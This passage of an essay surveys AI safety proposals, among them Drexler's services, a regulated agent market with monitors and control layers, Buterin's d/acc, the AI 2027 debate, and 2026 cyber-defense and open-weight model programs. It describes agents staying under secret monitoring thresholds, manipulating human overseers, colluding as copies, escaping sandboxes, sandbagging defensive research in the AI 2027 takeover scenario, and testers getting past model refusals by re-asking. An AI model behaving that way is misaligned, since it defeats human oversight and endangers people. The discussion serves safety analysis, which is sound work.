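Drexler's forecast has been most accurate about AI research. Developers use language models to generate training data for other models and to grade those models' answers, so AI is helping to improve AI without any one system rewriting itself. Each released model can remain a fixed product while its developers train the next.

The limits on each task have held up less well. In *Distributional AGI Safety*, Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025) reported that most models had a time horizon below three hours on software tasks. A model's time horizon is the length of task, in hours of skilled human work, that it completes about half the time. In *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (May 2026), the evaluation organization METR estimated the time horizon of an early version of Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more, beyond what its tests can measure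 reliably. A 16-hour project still has an end, so Drexler could call it a service. But it involves a long series of choices that nobody reviews as they happen, and it lacks the narrow scope and quick finish that made his translation example reassuring.

Current systems also divide their work differently from how Drexler imagined. A general model can run as an agent that splits up a project and hands the parts to copies of itself, with one copy designing, another testing and another writing the report. This resembles Drexler's chain of services, but the same model does every task.

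Drexler called for large numbers of diverse systems to make collusion harder. Copies of one model easily provide the numbers but not the diversity, and they often share records of earlier work. Drexler pointed out in 2023 that developers can make copies behave differently through further training or instructions, and can withhold memory and communication from them. This could help one copy notice mistakes that another made because of its role, but it can't be relied on to remove a flaw in the parameters they share. The 2026 attack on Hugging Face also showed that a large number of agents can still act together.

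Tomašev and colleagues at Google DeepMind see the same similarity as a potential benefit, since copies of one base model may have fewer conflicting goals and coordinate better. Both views are right about the facts. Copies of a trustworthy model conflict less, but copies of an untrustworthy one are poor checks on one another, so a system of many such services offers little more protection than one agent would.

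Even varied and well-behaved services could do harm together. In *Solipsistic Superintelligence is Unlikely to be Cooperative*, Trivedi, Jaques and colleagues (2026) imagine three competing AI reservation systems in San Francisco that learn to make phantom bookings so that their users are sure of a table. Restaurants' systems respond by overbooking, and pricing systems raise prices because demand seems high. By evening, "fully booked" restaurants have empty tables and hundreds of people can't get dinner, although each system did what its owner asked. Economists have found that pricing algorithms can similarly learn to keep prices above the competitive level without communicating. Testing each service separately can't rule out such results, because they depend on how the services respond to each other.

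The human decisions in the chain may weaken too. Trivedi and colleagues describe young radiologists who learn from images that AI has already annotated, while their senior colleagues lose the skill of reading scans unaided. Doctors then confirm the AI's suggestions, and the AI learns from their confirmations. Similarly, the chemists and ethics committees in the drug example could still sign every approval but become less able to tell when they should refuse.

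Drexler had warned of a related danger, that services might interact in ways that made the whole system behave like an agent with harmful goals, and called for more research on it. His conditions mainly cover systems that answer questions for people in a controlled setting, and provide much less guidance on thousands of agents that belong to different owners and trade with one another.

### A market with rules for agents

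Tomašev and colleagues, citing Drexler as a precedent, suggest that artificial general intelligence may first appear as a "patchwork", a network of agents that can jointly do what none of them can do alone. In their example, one agent takes on a financial report and asks a second to find company filings. A third extracts the figures, a fourth writes and runs code to analyze the trends, and the first writes the summary. Common standards for connecting agents make this cooperation easier, and cost encourages it, because the most capable model is too expensive for most jobs.

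A patchwork might emerge without anyone noticing. Developers can test a single model before releasing it, but nobody releases a network as a whole. The network's abilities could grow gradually, or jump when someone introduces better software for assigning tasks. The group therefore wants overseers to watch for networks that routinely solve problems no member could solve alone, and for clusters of agents that keep working closely together.

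They propose that agents do business in a controlled market with four layers of protection: the design of the market, safety standards for each agent, monitoring, and outside regulation. To see how the layers fit together, suppose the drug company wants to buy a prediction of side effects from another firm's agent.

Before it can offer its services, the agent needs a permanent cryptographic identity tied to a legally identified owner and certificates showing that it resists manipulation. Overseers must also be able to shut it down, along with any work it has passed to other agents. It registers as a tester of side effects, and this role determines which data and tools it can use. It works inside its own sandbox (a closed computing environment) and gets outside information only through approved channels. People check its outputs before those outputs affect anything outside the market.

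Because the job is serious, the agent deposits a bond. A software contract sets the payment, the computing limit and the data the agent must not touch. Ordinary software can't judge whether a prediction of side effects is good, so an AI judge from an independent body decides whether the work meets the contract. If an independent AI overseer finds malice or negligence, the bond goes to the injured party or to an insurance pool. A tamper-proof log records the transactions and decisions so that investigators can trace a harmful result to its cause.

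Other rules deal with harm that no single contract covers. Agents pay a fee to add material to a shared database, and the fee rises if the material is mostly repetition, for instance 95% the same as existing entries. A small tax on each interaction discourages agents from flooding others with requests. Circuit breakers, borrowed from stock exchanges, slow or halt trading when activity spikes. Barriers between parts of the market prevent an agent that runs code from directly accessing sensitive data.

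In such a market, a careless agent can undercut one that checks its work carefully, because checking takes more time and computing power. This is Alexander's race between Dr. Good and Dr. Amoral, with customers choosing the winner. Tomašev and colleagues want safety certificates that let careful agents charge more, and insurers that charge careless agents higher premiums. They concede that nobody can always estimate the risks of a complicated task in advance, which makes the right price hard to find.

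Monitoring has a similar weakness. Agents that learn the threshold for triggering a halt can stay just below it, so overseers would keep some thresholds secret and change them. Human reviewers may also not keep up with the number of transactions, and a capable system could overwhelm or manipulate them. The group would give some authority to automated overseers, which would also need oversight.

The measure closest to preserving plurality would prevent any agent, group of agents, owner or company that coordinates agents from gaining an outsized share of computing power or market influence. A dominant group could outcompete everyone else and then resist correction. The proposal includes taxing dangerous accumulation and adapting methods for identifying powerful people in social networks. It sets no threshold for an outsized share. It would also have to count copies of one model together, even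 when they work for different owners. Otherwise, a flaw in that model could affect much of a market that looked competitive.

Supporters of this approach can argue that transactions between agents are easier to inspect than the inside of one large model. This helps most when agents have to exchange messages or money to cooperate, and less when they are copies that would make the same choice anyway or when they learn to coordinate by watching prices. The four layers protect people best if they fail for different reasons. If the traders, the AI judge and the automated overseer all run on the same model, a trick that fools one of them could fool them all.

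People would also need a reason to use the market. Tomašev and colleagues want to keep it separate from the open internet, financial systems and critical infrastructure, but agents are most useful when they can affect those things. Each connection makes the market more useful but also gives a dangerous system another way to escape. Owners who find the rules too burdensome could let their agents trade elsewhere unless governments stopped them. The group recommends starting with small, well-defined uses and acknowledges that many of its measures don't exist yet in a working form.

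Someone also has to run the directory of identities, set the thresholds and hold the power to halt trading. Whoever captured those controls, whether a government, a company or the agents themselves, could turn off the protections or use them against others. Tomašev and colleagues recognize this danger and call for ways to keep the governors accountable, but don't say who should be able to overrule those governors.

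## Defensive acceleration: protecting a world with many powerful actors

Vitalik Buterin, whose Ethereum network keeps shared records that no single party controls, wants protections that work with nobody in charge, unlike the agent market of Tomašev and colleagues. In *My techno-optimism* (2023) he named this program d/acc, where "acc" stands for acceleration and "d" for defense, decentralization, democracy and differential. He wants people to speed up technologies that make defending easier than attacking, as long as they don't give more power to a central authority.

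The name plays on "e/acc", or effective accelerationism, a movement that wants technology in general to advance faster. Buterin shares much of its enthusiasm, citing the large rise in life expectancy over the last century. But he thinks the direction of progress matters as well as the speed, and that the pursuit of profit alone won't lead in the right direction. He credits effective altruists with the core of his idea, which they call differential technology development.

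Buterin's program aims to shift the offense-defense balance, which is how hard it is to cause harm with a technology compared with preventing that harm. Altman's hope that many good AIs would contain a few bad ones depends on this balance, as does Drexler's hope that better-resourced defenders could hold off a rogue agent. Both treat it mostly as a fact about the world, while Buterin thinks people can change it by choosing what to build.

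### Why decentralization needs easy defense

Buterin's favorite example is Switzerland, which gives its cantons much power and settles major questions by referendum. He thinks its government could be so decentralized partly because mountains make the country hard to invade. Mountains also helped the stateless societies of Zomia, a highland region of Southeast Asia, stay independent, whereas the open Eurasian steppe produced nothing similar. Where attack is easy, he expects either a war of all against all that ends in rule by the strongest, or a protector who takes charge and never gives up power.

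Buterin learned from experience that decentralized groups are bad at deciding whom to punish. He advised Gitcoin Grants, which distributes money to projects according to how many people support them. Some of the money went to Twitter influencers whom part of the community disliked, so he proposed letting people pay to *reduce* a project's funding. Many participants hated the idea. Good defenses leave a community with fewer decisions to make about whom to punish. If vaccines arrive quickly, for example, nobody has to hunt down people who spread a disease.

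The mountain examples are only suggestive evidence, since Buterin picked the cases that fit. Castles were also excellent defenses, and they helped lords rule over peasants. Buterin acknowledges this in a follow-up essay, *d/acc* (2025), where he says he wants defense like Switzerland's, not medieval feudalism's. So defense has to be easy, and ordinary people also have to be able to use it without permission from those in power.

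### Four kinds of defense

Buterin sorts defensive technology into four domains. Two protect the physical world, one at large scales and one at microscopic scales. The other two protect computers and information, and he distinguishes them by whether reasonable people would agree on who the attacker is.

In the large-scale physical domain, he thinks resilient infrastructure matters even more than missile defense, because most deaths in a nuclear war would probably come from broken supply chains. His example is Starlink, the satellite internet service that helped keep Ukraine connected during the Russian invasion. The example is awkward because a single company owns Starlink and can decide who uses it. Solar panels and batteries, which he praises in the later essay, fit his program better because each town can have its own.

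Against biological threats, he wants cleaner indoor air, through filters, ventilation and ultraviolet lamps that kill germs. In *My response to AI 2027* (2025) he estimates that better air could cut the transmission of airborne diseases by a factor of 4. Instant tests, so that infected people know to stay home, could cut it by a further factor of 3, and a modest boost to people's immune systems by another 1.5. Together these would cut transmission by a factor of 18. A disease like measles, which might spread from one person to 15 others in a population without immunity, would then spread to fewer than one on average and die out.

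These are rough guesses, and they assume that everybody is covered. If only half of all indoor contact happened in places with the better air, airborne transmission would fall to about 63% of its old level instead of 25%, and the combined reduction would be about 7-fold instead of 18-fold. One case of the same disease would still infect about two people, so it would keep spreading. Defenses of this kind can fail if many people don't adopt them.

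Buterin's main example in cybersecurity is the zero-knowledge proof, a cryptographic method for proving that a statement is true without revealing anything else. A website could check that a visitor is a unique citizen of some country without learning who the visitor is. It could then block fake accounts without building a database of names that a hacker could steal or a government could demand.

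Information defense deals with cases like misinformation, where people disagree about who is attacking whom. Buterin admires Community Notes, the system on Twitter (now X) that lets users add corrections to posts. Its algorithm favors notes that people across the political spectrum approve of, rather than those with the most votes, so a faction can't get its notes shown simply by being larger.

### What goes wrong without each part

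Buterin defends his combination by describing what happens when one part is missing. If people decentralize and accelerate without caring about defense, they may avoid a dictatorship, but they live with a constant risk of catastrophe or of a protector who takes over for good. He adds that this approach offers no way to prevent AIs from disempowering humanity as a whole. Scott Alexander made a similar criticism of OpenAI, using the example of every household receiving instructions for a bomb.

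A central authority put in charge of defense can itself be the danger. Buterin's example is Covid. He says that research funded by several major governments may have caused the pandemic, a disputed claim, and that the World Health Organization took years to acknowledge that the virus was airborne. Coercive measures then provoked a political backlash.

People who want decentralized defense but try to stop technological progress give up enormous benefits, and whoever cheats gets ahead. Buterin admits that holding technology back sometimes works, as it has so far with nuclear weapons, but he doesn't think it can work forever.

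### Why Buterin doubts that AIs will balance each other

Buterin considers a world of many rival superintelligences, which he calls "polytheistic AI", unstable. His reasons come partly from Ethereum, whose participants run several different programs that do the same job so that a bug in one can't bring down the network. The most popular program, Prysm, once ran on more than 70% of the network, and its share fell below 45% only because people deliberately pushed to reduce it. Markets left alone often produce natural monopolies because economies of scale favor the largest firm.

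Buterin expects superintelligent AIs that act independently of people to be harder to keep in balance. The strongest could use its abilities to improve itself and pull ahead quickly. Once AIs are more powerful than humans, no outside force could restore the balance the way Ethereum's community did. Even if the balance held, he thinks humans would end up as the AIs' pets.

He doesn't want a single global AI project either. In 2023 he ran nine small polls across three platforms, asking whether people would rather have one group monopolize advanced AI with a ten-year head start or have everyone wait ten years. A majority chose to wait in all nine, and in seven the margin was at least two to one. This held whether the proposed monopolist was a company, a government or an international body. His followers aren't a random sample of people, but the results do show that those he reaches have little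 trust in anyone with a monopoly.

Buterin's preferred path is to build AI as a tool that people steer closely, and later to connect it more directly to human brains. This proposal is separate from d/acc and much more speculative. It also leaves open what would protect people if somebody built an independent superintelligence first.

### Buying time with liability and a pause button

Critics in the AI safety community argued that people would have time to build all these defenses if strong AI were fifty years away, but may not if it is three years away and superintelligence follows three years later. In that case, speeding up the good technologies may not be enough, and somebody has to slow down the dangerous ones. Buterin called this the most compelling argument against his first essay. In his 2025 essay, he therefore considers what regulation he would support if the risk were high and superintelligence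 perhaps five years away.

He is wary of most rules for AI. A proposed California law, SB-1047, would have applied mainly to models that cost over $100 million to train. Soon afterwards, the Chinese company DeepSeek reported training a strong model for about $6 million, which made a rule based on cost look out of date. Governments also tend to exempt their militaries, which he considers the most likely source of a superintelligence disaster.

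Buterin's milder proposal is to make people liable for harm their AI causes. He would start with users, because they decide what an AI does. Liability would push them toward tools that follow instructions closely. Since some users couldn't pay for a catastrophe, he would extend liability to the companies that develop models or offer them as a service. He also suggests holding the owners of equipment liable if an AI hijacks it to do serious damage, which would give a laboratory a strong reason to secure its DNA printers. But a small hospital or water company with no security budget could then be sued for having been hacked, and Buterin warns against putting liability everywhere.

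If liability weren't enough, he would add a "soft pause", the ability to cut the world's available computing power by 90 to 99% for one or two years at a critical moment. Manufacturers would put a trusted chip in industrial AI hardware, and the hardware would stop working unless it received signatures every week from three different major international bodies, at least one of them without military ties. Consumer computers would be exempt, which is why the target isn't 100%.

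Because the signatures would authorize either every machine or none, nobody could keep an ally's data centers running while switching off a rival's. A government would therefore have little to gain from taking control of one of the bodies. Buterin contrasts this with American export controls, which restrict only the other side. He thinks a delay of a year or two would be very valuable, because people can do far more in a year when they know a crisis has arrived than when they are complacent.

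The pause button creates a small center of power, which is unusual in Buterin's program. All three signatures are necessary, so any one body could stop the world's AI data centers by refusing to sign, and could demand something in return for signing. This power is still much narrower than a world government's, because the bodies could only stop AI and couldn't use it. Buterin calls both measures stopgaps. He expects a laptop to be able to do anything dangerous that a supercomputer can do today in about five years, so defenses have to be ready by then.

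### The vulnerable world hypothesis

The most serious argument for central control is Bostrom's *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), which compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most balls so far have been white (beneficial) or gray (mixed). A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilization that invents it, and nobody can put a ball back.

Bostrom asks what would have happened if anyone had been able to set off a nuclear explosion with a battery, a piece of metal and two sheets of glass. Governments could try to keep the method secret or ban glass and metal, but students would work out the method, and there's too much glass and metal to ban. Extortionists, nihilists and people acting out of curiosity would destroy many cities. Humanity avoided this because enriched uranium and plutonium are hard to produce, which he puts down to luck.

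Nick Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis is that if technology keeps advancing, it will at some point make the devastation of civilization extremely likely, unless civilization leaves the "semi-anarchic default condition". In this condition, police can't reliably stop individuals from doing things that almost everyone condemns, countries can't reliably solve global problems together, and people's motives vary so much that a few, the "apocalyptic residual", would destroy civilization even if they suffered greatly for it. Bostrom defines devastation as harm at least as bad as the death of 15% of the world's population, or a fall of more than half in global output that lasts over a decade.

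If nuclear weapons were easy to make, ordinary policing would not be enough because it lets some criminals through. Suppose one person in ten million would use such a weapon, or about 800 people worldwide. If police stopped 99% of them, 8 cities would still be destroyed. Bostrom says that to do better, governments would need to watch everyone in real time, and he describes a wearable "freedom tag" that streams encrypted video and audio for computers to inspect. The Next Web (2019) lists his four ways to stabilize a vulnerable world: restricting technology, reducing the variety of human motives, extremely effective preventive policing and effective global governance.

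Bostrom claims only that it would be unreasonable to be confident the hypothesis is false, and he doesn't claim that his argument settles whether mass surveillance is desirable. But the argument is a problem for any plan to keep powerful technology widely distributed, because each additional actor who has it is another who might misuse a black ball.

Buterin replies that people should "armor the sheep" more and "hunt down all the wolves" less. Stopping every attacker requires one authority that can watch the whole world. If no such authority exists, countries that try to build one will alarm their rivals, who will arm themselves in response. If one exists, a powerful AI could take over its surveillance system and use it to attack. Buterin would therefore make potential targets harder to hurt, for example with clean air and secure software.

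Bostrom's framework allows for Buterin's reply. Bostrom says a period of vulnerability ends when protective technology makes it reasonably affordable to stop the damage, but that there may be no such technology for nuclear weapons. Buterin's reply therefore works well for pathogens and hacking, where defenses exist or are plausible, but poorly for a weapon like easy nukes. It shows that total surveillance might not be the only way out of some vulnerable worlds, but not that the next black ball will be a technology we can defend against.

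In *Vitalik's Response to AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, 2025), Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who forecasts AI progress, agreed that protecting potential victims, or "armoring the sheep", is better where possible. But he objected that societies deal with murder by catching murderers, because it isn't feasible to give everybody body armor. He would choose between the two approaches case by case, and for superintelligence he thinks the best protection is to make sure that the most powerful AIs are trustworthy.

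### The argument over *AI 2027*

*AI 2027*, a scenario published in April 2025 by Kokotajlo, Scott Alexander and others, became a test of what defense could do against a hostile superintelligence. In its darker ending, an American company called OpenBrain races a Chinese rival. Both companies' AIs are misaligned, and they end up cooperating as a single system called Consensus-1. In 2030 Consensus-1 quietly infects almost everyone with engineered diseases, triggers them with a chemical spray and sends drones to kill the survivors.

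In his July 2025 reply, Buterin objected that the leading AI in the scenario gains godlike powers while everyone else's defenses barely improve, even though scientists cure cancer and aging by 2029. He didn't dispute the speed of AI progress, but he expects it to take longer. If the strongest AI can cover the prairies with factories by 2030, he argued, the second-strongest should be able to install air filters and sensors in buildings. Constant genetic monitoring of the air would make it hard for a new disease to spread unnoticed. The defenses wouldn't have to be perfect, because a good chance that an attack would partly fail might deter an AI that already had a lot to lose.

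He made a similar case about hacking. An attacker who alone has a superhuman bug-finder will find many bugs. But if developers have the same tool, they can remove the bugs before releasing their software, and he expects this to favor defenders in the end. Against a superhumanly persuasive AI, he would give each person their own locally run AI to warn them about manipulation, so the superintelligent persuader would face a person with a slightly less capable adviser.

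Buterin names three conditions for these defenses to work. Consensus-1 must not control every local police force and military, it must not be able to hack everyone's defenses at once, and it must not dominate information so thoroughly that nobody wants to defend themselves. He doubts that superintelligences will stay balanced, but his defenses still require plurality, because somebody other than the leader has to build and run them. He says himself that technology has to spread widely enough to preserve a balance of power, and he has also proposed that governments enforce the spread by law. Followers who are defending themselves don't need to match the leader, only to be good enough to make an attack fail.

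Kokotajlo thinks the followers won't be good enough. He imagines the leading companies absorbing or outcompeting their rivals during 2028, a detail not explicit in the darker ending, leaving no independent second-strongest AI to install the filters. Even if one were left, he fears a six-month lag would be too long. He would be more hopeful if several companies stayed within three months of the frontier during the fastest period of progress, but at least one of their AIs would also have to be trustworthy. He expects that making an AI trustworthy would set a careful company back by more than three months.

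The most damaging objection to d/acc is that hostile AIs could be the ones designing the defenses. Abram Demski, an AI safety researcher, pointed out that by this stage AI would be designing all the important defensive technology, and the best AIs would be working together against humanity. If a vaccine or security tool threatened their plans, they could fail to develop it or produce a poor version. Kokotajlo added that OpenBrain's AIs could do this without being obvious, by pursuing many impressive defensive projects and leaving out the few that would stop them.

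The researcher Tom Davidson suggested a way to catch an AI that holds back defensive ideas. OpenBrain's employees don't want to die, so they could ask the AI for the 50 most promising defenses and ask human experts for 50 of their own. If the experts had an excellent idea that the AI had missed, that would be evidence of holding back, and the company could retrain the AI. Davidson conceded that a real company probably wouldn't go to so much trouble. Kokotajlo replied that missing ideas are rarely conclusive evidence. He said OpenAI hasn't adopted many of the reforms that outside experts would recommend for preventing concentrated power, and people can't agree on whether that is sinister or ordinary.

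Davidson's test would work best in fields where human experts still understand the problem, such as air filtration, where people already know what a good filter does. The test would be much weaker for a vaccine against a disease that nobody had imagined, and people would depend most on AI for defenses of this kind. This is a good reason to build as many defenses as possible before AI surpasses the experts who could check them.

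Davidson was also less worried about a six-month lag, because building factories and installing equipment takes years for attackers as well as defenders. In Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein's terms, a long attack time lets a lagging rival catch up. This argument depends on the attack needing much physical construction, which an attack by hacking or persuasion might not.

The participants also disagreed about whether several misaligned AIs would keep one another in check. Lukas Finnveden expected them to unite against humanity and share the gains. Davidson replied that any one AI could betray the others for a reward from humans, whose courts and contracts make their promises more believable. Finnveden doubted that humans would offer enough, and another commenter, Thane Ruthenis, argued that humans couldn't hold a superintelligence to any deal. Demski doubted that more companies would help much,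 since even thousands would train their AIs with similar methods and data.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the first people to warn about superintelligence, raised a different objection to Buterin's optimism. He asked why, if defense naturally keeps up with attack, nobody had already built an AI that talks people out of delusions caused by chatbots. His question is a fair reminder that a defense can be possible without anyone having funded and installed it.

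Kokotajlo agreed with Buterin that hostility to open-source AI becomes riskier if defense is possible, and that a slower timeline leaves more room for defensive technology. He also rejected the idea that building one trustworthy AI hegemon is the only way forward, and said he would rather have countries govern AI development together. He challenged Buterin to write his own scenario showing who builds the defensive tools, and when, before OpenBrain's AIs can interfere.

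### Early access for defenders in 2026

By 2026 AI companies were running a real version of Buterin's bug-finding race, but under very different rules. In April Anthropic launched Project Glasswing, which gave selected organizations access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model unusually good at finding software flaws. Anthropic did not release the model to the public. *Anthropic launches Project Glasswing for cyber defence* (Tarre, 2026) names Amazon, Apple and Microsoft among the first partners and reports that about 40 other organizations would also get access. The model can help attackers as well as defenders find flaws, so it matters who gets to use it first.

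After about a month, Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reported that the partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws in their software. Mozilla fixed 271 flaws in one version of its Firefox browser, over ten times as many as it had found in an earlier version with an older Anthropic model. These are Anthropic's figures about its own product, but there is also independent evidence.

*Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?* (Mosk, 2026) compares large US technology firms that had access to frontier AI with Chinese and Russian firms that didn't, using all publicly disclosed flaws. The firms with access more than doubled their disclosures relative to the others and fixed reported flaws as quickly as before. The share of flaws that attackers exploited within a month of disclosure fell by about two thirds.

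That last figure isn't evidence that attacks declined, because the number of flaws that attackers exploited didn't change. If attackers exploit 3 flaws out of 100 in one period and 3 out of 300 in the next, the share falls by two thirds even though they exploit just as many. The study is good evidence that finding flaws in bulk didn't help attackers exploit more of them. American firms also differ from Chinese and Russian ones in more ways than their access to Mythos, so the comparison may overstate or understate the model's effect.

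Fixing flaws has proved much harder than finding them, especially in open-source software, which volunteers often maintain. By late May, Anthropic estimated that it had reported 530 serious flaws to open-source maintainers, who had patched 75 of them. Some maintainers asked it to slow down. Anthropic said that many patches were still to come because it had sent the reports only recently.

The later figures aren't much better. Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (2026) describes how the vulnerability researcher Patrick Garrity examined Anthropic's public records in November. Anthropic claimed to have found 37,966 flaws, but its public ledger contained only 7,349. After removing duplicates and withdrawn reports, Garrity counted 5,276. Of these, 217 had a public fix, which is about 4% of his count and 0.6% of the number claimed. Daniel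 Stenberg, who maintains the widely used program cURL, examined 34 of the 45 reports he had received and concluded that 19 weren't vulnerabilities.

Garrity's and Mosk's results are compatible because they mostly concern different defenders. A large firm with access can assign engineers to its own code, while a volunteer has to check each of many reports about widely used code. The benefit of early access has therefore gone mainly to organizations that already had strong security teams.

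Even well-resourced defenders can patch too fast. In November 2026, outages hit airlines, banks and an internal network at the US National Security Agency, and officials found no sign of a cyberattack. ASPI's *US officials find no cyberattack behind a week of outages* (2026) cites a newspaper report that Wall Street executives and the agency had told Congress that rushed fixes for flaws found by AI had temporarily overwhelmed systems. If that is right, defenders caused some of the disruption.

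OpenAI runs a similar program named Daybreak. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reports that in August 2026 OpenAI gave vetted defenders GPT-5.6-Cyber, which refuses fewer hacking requests than the public version. OpenAI's *Daybreak for Frontline Defenders* (2026) then announced $1 billion in subsidized access, training and support, beginning with US organizations such as water utilities, community banks and local governments. About 2,000 organizations and workspaces were already using Daybreak. The funding goes some way toward helping defenders whom Glasswing's first partners didn't represent, but OpenAI wants it used within six months, and much of it pays for OpenAI's own products.

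Some of these defenders have had good results. The EU's cybersecurity agencies used models from OpenAI and others to review 27 software projects, and maintainers confirmed 95% of the 88 possible flaws they assessed, according to OpenAI's *Strengthening NATO and allied cyber defenses with AI*. Stenberg's experience was much worse, which suggests that results depend heavily on the software and on how carefully people check the findings before reporting them.

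### Defense that depends on a center

Glasswing and Daybreak serve d/acc's goal of defense but not its goal of decentralization, because the company that built the model decides who counts as a defender, sets the conditions and can end the arrangement. In June Anthropic added about 150 organizations in more than 15 countries to Glasswing, but its *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) estimates that hundreds of thousands of organizations, researchers and maintainers will probably need the most advanced tools. Glasswing's roughly 200 partners are at most 0.1% of that number.

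Access to restricted models has largely followed national alliances. Mosk concludes that restricted release leaves some countries with more secure software than others. OpenAI has given access to NATO and to cyber agencies in France, Germany and Poland. Singh reported in November, in *CERT-In Gets Access to Anthropic's Mythos AI*, that India's national cyber agency had gained access to Mythos Preview for small, controlled experiments, about seven months after the American launch partners. Chinese hospitals also depend on software, and their patients pose no more danger than patients elsewhere.

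Defenders who rely on a central provider also share its weak points, whereas Buterin's air filter keeps running whatever happens to its manufacturer. On June 12, 2026, the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend all access by foreign nationals to two newer models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the company had to switch off both models for every customer to comply. VPNCentral's *Anthropic Blocks Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Access After US Government Directive* reports that vetted partners lost Mythos 5 as well. Anthropic's other models kept working, so this did not end Glasswing, but it showed that a single order could take a defensive tool away from everyone at once.

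The subsidies can deepen this dependence. The Next Web's *OpenAI puts $1bn behind cyber defence for water utilities and community banks* points out that the program makes defense cheaper for organizations with no security budget and installs OpenAI's models inside the systems that run water treatment and regional banking. If many utilities use the same model to check their code, they may all miss the same flaw.

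Buterin anticipated part of the reason that defense has developed this way, which is that tools nobody controls are hard to sell. In 2025 he noted that most of the leading projects in the fields he favors were proprietary. He hopes to pay for open alternatives with new ways of funding public goods, in which panels of people compare some projects and AI models extend their judgments to thousands of others. None of the funding he describes yet comes close to the $1 billion that OpenAI can offer.

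Anthropic has a serious argument for keeping control of a model like Mythos. It says that no company, including Anthropic, has safeguards strong enough to prevent misuse of such a model, and that releasing one without them would make hacking cheap and easy for almost anyone. On that view, giving selected defenders a head start is the best available option while everyone else patches. Buterin also describes a dangerous early period in the bug-finding race, before developers everywhere have the tools to clean up their code.

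The head start won't last long, though. In June 2026 Anthropic expected many other companies to have models as capable as Mythos Preview within 6 to 12 months, and some might release them without safeguards. Defenders outside the programs would then face those models with only the fixes they had made by then. Weaker tools that anyone can buy may help them more than Mythos does. In the three weeks after Anthropic opened a code-scanning product to its business customers, those customers used a publicly available model to patch over 2,100 flaws. They managed this mostly because they were fixing their own code.

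## Open-weight models as a check on concentrated AI

A company that sells access to a model can withdraw it, as Anthropic did with Fable 5, but nobody can take back model weights that people have already downloaded. Releasing weights therefore looks like a more dependable way to prevent a few actors from controlling AI. Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, made the best-known safety case for this in his July 2024 essay *Open Source AI Is the Path Forward*, published the same day Meta released the weights of its Llama 3.1 models.

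"Open source" was a generous description. The Open Source Initiative, which maintains the usual definition of the term, had objected in 2023 that Meta restricted how people could use Llama 2, according to Entrepreneur's *Mark Zuckerberg Says Apple's 'Constrained' Platform Is the 'Major Reason' He's Pushing*. But Zuckerberg's safety argument depends only on the weights being available.

He expects that if nobody released the weights of advanced models, hostile states would steal them, since a model can fit on a thumb drive. A few big companies and America's adversaries would then have the best AI, while startups, universities and small businesses would go without.

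Zuckerberg expects openness to reduce accidents because outsiders can inspect the systems. He also argues that if everyone has models of a similar generation, governments and institutions with more computing power can hold off bad actors who have less. His example is Meta's social networks, where the company's larger AI systems catch attackers who use smaller ones.

### Equal models, unequal computers

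Altman argued in 2015 that many AIs would stop the occasional bad one, because good people outnumber bad ones. Zuckerberg adds that the good side should win even against a skilled attacker, because it can run far more copies of the same model.

But this reason undermines his hope of preventing concentration. If the side with the most computers wins whenever everyone has the same model, open weights do little to limit an actor that owns most of the world's data centers, and they don't protect a citizen from a government or a small country from a large one. They do prevent a company from being the only one with a capable model, which greatly benefits its customers and competitors.

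Most people can't run the strongest open models themselves. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at four bits each, takes up about 500 gigabytes, roughly 30 times the memory of a 16-gigabyte laptop. Its users therefore rent computers from cloud companies. They still have more freedom than users of a closed model, because several cloud companies can host the same weights and a customer dropped by one can move to another.

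Governments can restrict access to computing power separately from access to model weights. In November 2026 the US Commerce Department announced a rule requiring chip suppliers to get permission before selling advanced chips to data centers that rent large amounts of computing power to Chinese companies. VOA's *US moves to restrict China's remote access to advanced SI chips* puts the limit at the equivalent of about 330 of Nvidia's more advanced chips. A Chinese startup could download any open model and still struggle to get enough computing power to serve it to millions of customers.

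Zuckerberg's claim about small attackers also depends on how many organizations the larger side has to protect. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) estimated that one long simulated cyberattack with GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, costs about $46. At that price, an attacker with $9,200 could make 200 attempts, and a government agency with a thousand times the money could make 200,000 runs to look for weaknesses first. But if the agency had to protect 5,000 organizations separately, it could make only 40 runs for each, while the attacker could use all 200 against one of them.

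The agency does much better when one discovery protects everybody, such as a flaw in software that all 5,000 organizations use. It does worse against an engineered disease, because vaccinating people takes more than extra computing power. Zuckerberg's own example is unusually easy because Meta owns the network it defends, can see every account and can delete any it chooses.

### Why nobody can undo a release

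To release a model's weights, a developer uploads a set of large files to a site such as Hugging Face, which Nvidia is buying. Anyone can then copy the files to their own computers or post them elsewhere. The developer doesn't know who has the files or how they are being used.

The developer of a closed model can watch how people use it, run a second program that blocks dangerous requests, ban a user, or fix a weakness for everyone at once. AISI explains in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (July 2026) that a developer permanently loses these options once the weights are public. The main remaining safeguard is the model's training to refuse harmful requests, which users can often undo by training the model a little further on examples of compliance.

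AISI's testers used a simpler method on DeepSeek's V4-Pro, another Chinese open-weight model. When it occasionally refused hacking tasks, they got past the refusals by asking again.

A developer can publish a corrected version of an open-weight model, but that works less well than a security update for ordinary software. People who use a web browser want its flaws fixed, whereas someone who has deliberately removed a model's safeguards has no reason to install a version that restores them.

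The same permanence helps honest users. After the US government's order against Fable 5, which it later reversed, the defense contractor Palantir advised its customers to use open-weight models so they could "control their fate", according to Lawfare. Users of open models also don't depend on a developer's judgment about what counts as misuse. When Hugging Face investigated the break-in by OpenAI's agents, safeguards on leading US models kept them from helping, so the company used GLM-5.2, as Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports.

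### How much harm does a release add?

The usual way to judge a release is by its marginal risk, meaning the harm it makes possible beyond what people can already do with existing tools. Zuckerberg used a version of this test when he argued that the starting point should be whether a model enables more harm than a search engine does. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, compared open models with closed ones and with older technology. They concluded that the research available then was not enough to tell how much risk open models added.

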